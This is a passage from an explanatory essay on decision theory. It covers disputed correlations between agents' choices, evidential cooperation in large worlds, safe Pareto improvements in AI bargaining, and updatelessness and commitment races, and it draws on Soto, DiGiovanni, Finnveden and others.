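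The result would be different if both programs took their "random" numbers from the same algorithm with the same starting value, because they would then explore in the same rounds. Alice would conclude that p is 1, but that figure reflects the shared random numbers and may have little to do with how similarly the two programs reason. Soto's more hopeful story seems to require that Bob can respond to Alice's random act, either because he can predict it from her code or because they will meet again.

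*Embedded Agency* credits exploration with basing an agent's expectations on experience, but associates its failures with cases where another part of the environment behaves like the agent. Evidential cooperation depends on such cases. Exploration also helps mainly in repeated problems, where an agent can use what it learned earlier. An agent that cooperates at random with someone it can never observe learns nothing from it.

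### Merging two sets of heuristics

In a follow-up post of 11 March 2024, Soto asks what agents should do if they already know that they disagree. Two agents, A and B, have formed a coalition and are considering an act a, which they hope is evidence that a third agent, C, will do c. For example, people who want human happiness might spend some resources on making paperclips, in the hope that a distant AI that wants paperclips spends some on human happiness. A thinks C will do c with probability 0.9 if the coalition does a, and 0.3 if it doesn't. B thinks the correlation is much weaker. Whatever the coalition does, it can test only one of A's two probabilities.

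Soto added a third agent to keep the disagreement simple, so that A and B are asking the same question. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players ask slightly different questions, since Alice estimates what Bob does if she cooperates, while Bob estimates what Alice does if he cooperates.

A and B could look for another act on which they agree, which Soto dismisses as boring. They could also average their credences, but the answer may depend on how they do it. Suppose that doing *a* loses 8 units of value and *c* is worth 20. A puts the chance of *c* at 0.9 if *a* is done and 0.3 if it isn't, while B puts it at 0.5 and 0.4. (Only A's figures are Soto's.) The increase in the chance of *c* is then worth 12 units by A's figures and 2 by B's, so only A thinks *a* is worth doing. If they average the two pairs of figures, they get 0.7 and 0.35, and the increase is worth 7 units, which is less than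 the 8 lost.

But they could instead average their probabilities for each combination of acts and then calculate the conditional probabilities from those averages. If A had thought the coalition 80% likely to do a, and B only 20%, this method gives 0.82 and 0.38. The act is now worth 8.8, so they should go ahead, even though they have changed only the method of averaging and not their beliefs.

Soto prefers to compare the heuristics that produced the credences. A and B can't find out directly what C does, but they can test their heuristics on other mathematical questions and see which predict better. In terms of logical inductors, they could take the traders that have done best in each market and combine their bets. This takes fairly little computation, but a trader may have a high score only because its rivals were weak. Soto's more thorough method is to run a single inductor that contains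 both sets of traders, starts from the average of their initial weights, and receives everything either agent has observed, so that the traders compete directly. This takes far more computation, and pooling the best traders may be good enough if A and B have specialized in unrelated areas of mathematics.

Merging gives A and B a single answer and removes heuristics that the other agent's evidence shows to be bad. It doesn't reveal a correct correlation, because there may be none, and the answer can still depend on the averaged starting weights. They also have to trust that heuristics which did well on checkable questions will do well on the question about C. Soto accepts this, since all learning relies on generalization, and he regards merging as the best one can hope for philosophically, although probably hard in practice. (He also notes that an inductor can learn too much for this purpose.)

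Alice and Bob would find it harder to agree than A and B do. If they can't communicate, each would have to guess the other's traders, starting weights and observations before running the merged inductor. Soto suggests that merging might be another approach both agents would naturally choose, but if either guessed wrong, they would run different inductors and could still disagree.

### Listening to a shared computation

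One commenter on Soto's posts argues that agents should create correlations rather than take them as given and estimate them. On this view, Alice has little influence over a distant program that doesn't already take her into account. She and the other agent should both choose to be guided by a third computation, which the commenter calls a contract or an adjudicator. They create the correlation by committing to follow the contract before they know its output. The contract can be much simpler than either agent, so both can understand it completely without understanding each other.

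*Who's afraid of acausal trades* contains a similar idea. It distinguishes using existing coordination, for instance between one agent's decisions at different times, from establishing coordination between agents who had never thought about each other. Agents can establish new coordination by starting to listen to a shared computation.

Another commenter asks how Alice could know that Bob, a large and messy agent, will follow the contract, since she wastes her resources if he doesn't. In repeated causal dealings, she could check what he had signed. If she can't observe him, she has to judge how likely he is to follow the contract if she does, which is again a belief about correlation. The proposal makes this belief easier to form, because a small, well-known contract gives Alice something specific to look for in Bob's code. If she can prove that his program obeys the contract, she no longer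 needs to rely on her sense of how similar they are.

### The same difficulty in bargaining

Researchers studying safe Pareto improvements ran into a related problem. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs could keep the same demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

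However, Alice may fear that Bob will demand more once he knows that failure will do less harm. She wants to know that his demands are the same as they would have been if she had refused the arrangement. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for work on such questions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs. An earlier result by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to join, but it assumes that agents can verify precisely how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. The agenda lists these "verifiable counterfactuals" among the assumptions to relax or understand better.

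DiGiovanni had described the obstacle in June 2025. If Alice can't tell by inspection that Bob's program has the required structure, she has to interpret what she knows about him to judge what he would do in other circumstances. Bob may interpret his own program differently, and DiGiovanni saw no obvious way to resolve this. Soto's Alice and Bob face the same problem when they disagree about what a commitment in Alice's code would lead Bob to do.

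Alice might avoid this problem by giving her AI a surrogate goal, which is an extra thing for it to care about so that others threaten that instead of what she really values. DiGiovanni suggests that if she then leaves all bargaining to the AI, others might only need to check the existing program to confirm that she has changed its goal, and not what it would have demanded otherwise. One of the agenda's research questions is whether this works without precise verification of counterfactuals.

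## What follows for cooperation at a distance and for updatelessness

Soto's argument matters most directly to people who want to act on ECL. They can't exchange messages with distant agents, start with small deals or watch what those agents do, so they can use few of the remedies above and have to act on an estimate.

### When helping distant values pays

Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* relies on the principle that we should benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. How much this principle should change someone's plans depends on how strongly their decisions correlate with those of agents who hold other values and with those of agents who share their own.

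An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose Alice can give up 1 unit of what she values to provide 3 units of what a million distant agents value, and each of them can do the same for her. Another million distant agents share her values and face her choice. If her giving raises the probability of giving by 5 percentage points for each agent with other values, she should expect 50,000 more gifts from them, worth 150,000 units to her. But her giving also raises the probability that the agents who share her values give. If that probability rises by 10 points, she should expect 100,000 more gifts from them, each giving up 1 unit of what she values. Her net gain is then 50,000 units. If the probability for agents with other values rises by 2 points instead of 5, she gains 60,000 units and loses 100,000, so she shouldn't give.

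Oesterheld replies to the worry about weak correlations that there are very many agents. That doesn't help here, because a larger universe contains more agents of both kinds. Better terms of trade do help. If giving up 1 unit provides 100 units to others, as in Oesterheld's example, the first correlation only has to exceed a hundredth of the second.

Soto says people who research acausal trade have different intuitions about how strongly we correlate with other kinds of agents. In this example, a researcher whose estimate is 5 points would give, and one whose estimate is 2 points would not. Neither will ever observe anything that shows who was right.

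DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, which is the unfavourable case in the example.

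The correlation may also depend on what counts as the decision. DiGiovanni had pointed out in June 2025 that "deciding to do ECL" could mean committing to cooperate with whoever makes the same commitment, or performing one particular cooperative act. Agents with very different values could all consider the commitment, but few of them will face anything like a human donor's choice between two charities, so the correlation is presumably weaker for a single act.

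Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), gives a reason to expect correlated agents to share values. (Buhler later published the essay with a warning that it may not reflect current views.) For two agents to correlate, they must not only accept the same decision theory but also process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, and a human's conclusions can change with mood or with who presents the argument. When two agents meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which shapes values too. Buhler asks who is more likely to decide as Alice does after lunch: Alice before lunch, or a randomly chosen agent elsewhere in the universe who also believes in cooperation at a distance. If it's the earlier Alice, most of the agents correlated with Alice already want what she wants.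 Buhler thinks she can't reliably help the rest because their values are too hard to predict.

These doubts would stand even if Soto were wrong, because correlations could be matters of fact and we could still correlate mainly with people like ourselves. Buhler writes as though correlations were facts, and says in a footnote that the conclusions would be the same otherwise. Soto's argument adds the possibility that more research won't settle how strong the correlations are. Two people could agree about where distant agents come from and how they think, and still disagree about how much evidence a human's choice gives about theirs.

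### Paying to find out

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), Finnveden works out when an EDT agent would give something up to learn more about correlations between agents' choices. Finnveden assumes that agents can't predict or observe each other's choices, so their choices correlate only because they may be running similar algorithms.

If the agents are in similar positions and the evidence would bring their estimates together, then, as common sense suggests, they gather evidence that is easy to get and could change whether a deal looks worthwhile. In the example above, suppose the correlation with agents who hold other values is equally likely to be 8 points or 2. Giving regardless is worth 50,000 units on average. The average rises to 70,000 if everyone finds out the figure first and gives only when it is 8.

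The answer is less obvious when one person thinks she can influence another who doesn't think he can influence her. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice raises the chance that Bob makes the matching choice by 50 percentage points, but has no bearing on Carol's. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice. If Alice pays Bob, this is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she pays Carol, it is evidence that Bob pays Alice, and she gets an expected $1.50 for her $1. So Alice should pay Carol, who thinks her own choice influences Alice's.

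Finnveden then lets them pay 10 cents to learn whether one of these influences is total or absent, which are equally likely. Suppose Alice checks her influence over Bob and pays Carol only if it exists. If Bob follows the same policy, he will often find that he has no influence over Carol and pay nothing, so Alice's expected profit falls from 50 cents to 15. If Alice instead checks whether Carol influences her, and Bob checks whether Alice influences him, Alice's profit rises to 90 cents.

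What Carol believes about her influence is a fact about Carol, so Soto's argument doesn't rule out Alice learning it. The argument applies instead to the prior that specifies how much each piece of evidence should change a correlation. Finnveden stipulates this prior and warns that the results would probably not hold for arbitrary priors "with unjustified correlations in them". If Soto is right, there may be no fact that makes one agent's correlations justified and another's not, at least in cases that never arise. Two agents could then get the same evidence and disagree more about the correlations than they did before.

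Finnveden also considers what kind of successor an EDT agent would build. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One available program always defects. Another uses its maker's prior, and would cooperate if Alice deployed it. This program expects Bob's version to make the same choice it does, and there is a 50% chance that Bob has deployed that version, so cooperating has an expected value of $5 minus the $1 payment. But Alice believes that her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or his program's behavior, so she deploys the defector and saves $1. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help the agents who correlated with the original agent when it chose the successor, and to ignore the successor's own correlations, though the successor should still look for evidence about who those agents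 were.

### Paying after the coin has landed

An updateless agent is tied more thoroughly to an earlier point of view, because it follows the policy that looked best from an earlier prior even after learning which situation it is in. Soto discussed such agents in a post of 8 February 2024, a month before the essay on correlations, because he had heard people say that superintelligences would avoid problems with acausal trade by being updateless.

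He explains the appeal with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks Alice for $100. If it lands tails, they give her $1,000 if they predict that she would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, committing to pay before the toss is worth half of $1,000 minus half of $100, or $450, and refusing is worth nothing. At these stakes, committing is better as long as the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

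Once Alice has seen heads, though, she can no longer win the $1,000. She keeps her $100 under either causal or evidential decision theory, although a minute earlier she would gladly have committed to paying. An updateless Alice pays even without a commitment, because she decides using her prior, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

Soto then replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π. Alice pays $100 if it is even and stands to receive $1,000 if it is odd. As long as she doesn't know the digit, the commitment is still worth $450. But she can calculate the digit, and one of the two cases was always mathematically impossible. If the digit is even, an updateless Alice pays $100 because of the $1,000 she would have received in the impossible case.

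If Alice calculates the digit and lets her choice depend on it, she loses the $450 deal, but if she never lets anything depend on it, she can't use it when it would help her. She could avoid this trade-off if she knew exactly when the digit would be useful. For example, if only a quiz show host would ever ask for it, she could commit to calculating it for the quiz and ignoring it everywhere else. Usually she doesn't know when it will be useful, and she faces the same trade-off with every fact she might learn.

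She could try to learn everything first and then decide what to use. Soto argues that if the way she decides depends on what she has learned, she has lost the advantage of committing, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless.

### Committing before looking

The mugging is unlikely, but Soto thinks bargaining often has the same structure. His example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Macé, Clifton and Kollin's version (*Open-minded updatelessness*, 2023), Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash.

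A sensible plan for Alice would be to see what Bob does and swerve if he doesn't. But if Bob can predict this plan, he will go straight, and Alice gets −1. If she commits to going straight whatever happens, a Bob who predicts that will swerve. If she thinks there is a chance c that he goes straight anyway, her commitment is worth −10c, which is better than −1 when c is below 10%. If Alice and Bob each put the chance that the other does this at 5%, both commit and they crash.

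Alice also has a reason to commit before thinking very hard. If she thinks about Bob, she may learn that he has already committed, and she would then want to swerve. This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other will do. An updateless agent may enter such a race with the beliefs it held when it knew least.

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, describes a similar incentive for AIs that bargain through programs. Bob could look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, which would make conflict less likely. But Alice can gain by adding a clause that demands more if he looked, since someone who looks is probably planning to accommodate her. If Bob expects such a clause, he may prefer to choose without looking. DiGiovanni adds that following the same decision theory wouldn't guarantee compatible choices, because agents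 can still differ in how they model the problem and which evidence they find important. This argument doesn't need Soto's thesis either, because there is a fact about what Alice's program contains, even if Bob has a reason not to find it out.

A race of this kind needs agents who can predict or observe one another. According to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a companion piece on common confusions about ECL, the idea of such a race doesn't seem to make much sense for ECL alone, where agents usually don't want to verify whether the other cooperates. Someone who only wants to practise ECL must therefore worry about estimating correlations, but probably not about committing too late.

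### Correlations taken from an early prior

Both problems arise when an updateless agent has to estimate a correlation. In the π version of the mugging, the value of paying depends on what the predictor would do if the digit had the other parity. That case is mathematically impossible, like the one Alice's p concerns if her program in fact defects. The updateless agent uses its prior to estimate what the predictor would do, and Soto sees nothing that would make every agent reach the same estimate.

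Updatelessness can also make such a disagreement harder to resolve. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with p = 0.4 might eventually try cooperating, because a long run of defections lowers q. An updateless agent would do this only if the best policy according to its prior allowed for it. An updateless agent with p = 0.9 could go on cooperating with a partner that always defects, if its prior gave such partners too little weight to affect its policy.

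Alice could put off choosing a policy until she has better heuristics for judging correlations, but if she learns what Bob does before she chooses, p equals q and the correlation is gone. In his follow-up post on merging heuristics, Soto points out that she may acquire the heuristics and this unwanted knowledge together. For example, the only way to learn a good enough heuristic for comparing two cases may be to study mathematics that also shows her that the first case never happens, which leaves her with no correlation to judge.

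Some logical inductor with strange enough starting weights would have the heuristic without the knowledge. But to find it, Alice would have to search through many inductors, and she would learn a lot of mathematics along the way. She would also have to already know what answer she was looking for.

### Whether updateless agents must stay ignorant

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's February post, arguing that updatelessness never requires anyone to avoid information. On his view, an updateless agent reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so the news can't harm it. The exception is when someone else punishes the agent for having learned something, and Yudkowsky thinks the punisher must lose by doing so.

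Soto agreed that his picture of a frightened agent was a caricature. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and plan to act on what it learns, but it has to decide in advance which information its later acts will depend on. If Alice lets her choice depend on Bob's, she can avoid a crash, but he can pressure her into giving way. Choosing independently of him would prevent that but risk a crash. Soto knows of no rule that gives the right answer whatever an agent believes, so agents with different priors will decide differently.

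This seems to answer Yudkowsky's objection. He is right about what updateless agents can know, but the crash in Chicken requires only that both drivers decide, from their priors, to ignore the same piece of news.

Yudkowsky also expects superintelligences to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve, and bargaining may be similar, since smarter agents get better both at finding ways to cooperate and at finding ways to take a little more. In the post, he put the chance below 50% that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or coordinate easily from the start without commitment races. His 20% estimate for failures over correlations excludes such races.

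One commenter suggested that Alice could discourage bullying by sometimes refusing to swerve for a driver who has committed to going straight. If Bob's payoffs are the same as hers, she would need to crash just over 10% of the time for him to do worse than if he had yielded. Soto answers that this works only if Bob responds as Alice hopes. Bob might have his own idea of a fair outcome and commit to punishing anyone whose idea is too different from his.

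### Updating on calculations only

Soto notes that complete updatelessness is one end of a range, and that an agent could update on some kinds of information and not on others. Another commenter suggests that a natural choice is to update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay when the coin lands heads but would refuse once it had calculated the digit of π. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so the commenter expects commitment races to end reasonably. The agent would lose money in the π version, but the commenter expects such cases to be rare.

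Soto replies, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, though he allows that this may not matter in practice. He is more concerned that other agents may not adopt the rule. He would give up the advantages of ignoring calculations if he were very sure that everyone else would too, but he doesn't think that is very likely. The commenter asks why it should matter if a few agents behave differently, and whether any realistic bargain rewards ignoring a calculation. Soto doesn't give a worked example, so his replies are a weaker objection to the proposal than Chicken is to complete updatelessness.

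Updating on every calculation does less for evidential cooperation. An agent that does this loses its correlation with any agent simple enough for it to predict. With agents too complex to predict, it still relies on whatever heuristics it has at the time, and these can differ from the other agent's.

### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues address a different weakness of early commitments: an agent may not have thought of some possibilities when it made them. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy still available, judged from that prior, without updating on the observation that brought the possibility to mind.

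They illustrate this with the game of Chicken. Alice plans to go straight because she expects the other driver to predict this and swerve. The other driver goes straight anyway, and it occurs to her that some drivers might be "crazy" and never swerve. She decides what probability she should have given this from the start, and swerves if it is above 10%. At one half, for example, going straight is worth −5 and swerving −1.

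But a normal driver who can predict this will go straight to make her think of crazy drivers. Against that driver, an open-minded Alice ends up with 1 unit less than a closed-minded Alice would. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both optimal by the agent's revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal approach and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

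Soto sees open-mindedness as a way of finding partial commitments that look good given what we know now, but he doesn't think it removes the trade-off between learning and commitment. A commenter defends open-mindedness by arguing that if an agent has specific reasons to expect harm from it, the approach itself can recommend stopping, and that without such reasons, expecting harm would be arbitrary.

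Disagreements about correlations depend a lot on how agents choose the revised prior. Macé and colleagues assume that agents already have a theory for choosing it, and leave logical counterfactuals for later work. Two open-minded agents could therefore think of the same possibilities and still give them different correlations.

Macé and colleagues allow an agent's principles for setting priors to change as it reflects. DiGiovanni suggested in 2025 that agents should also be able to make any other refinement that a "maximally wise" version of themselves would endorse. Either kind of revision could lead two agents to abandon a way of estimating correlations that both came to regard as naive. But it is hard to say in advance what "maximally wise" means. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that commits to doing what its wisest self would have wanted, but defines that self by its current hypotheses and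 current principles for setting priors. Later it stops believing that rational agents should reason from priors at all, but its commitment still binds it to reason from them.
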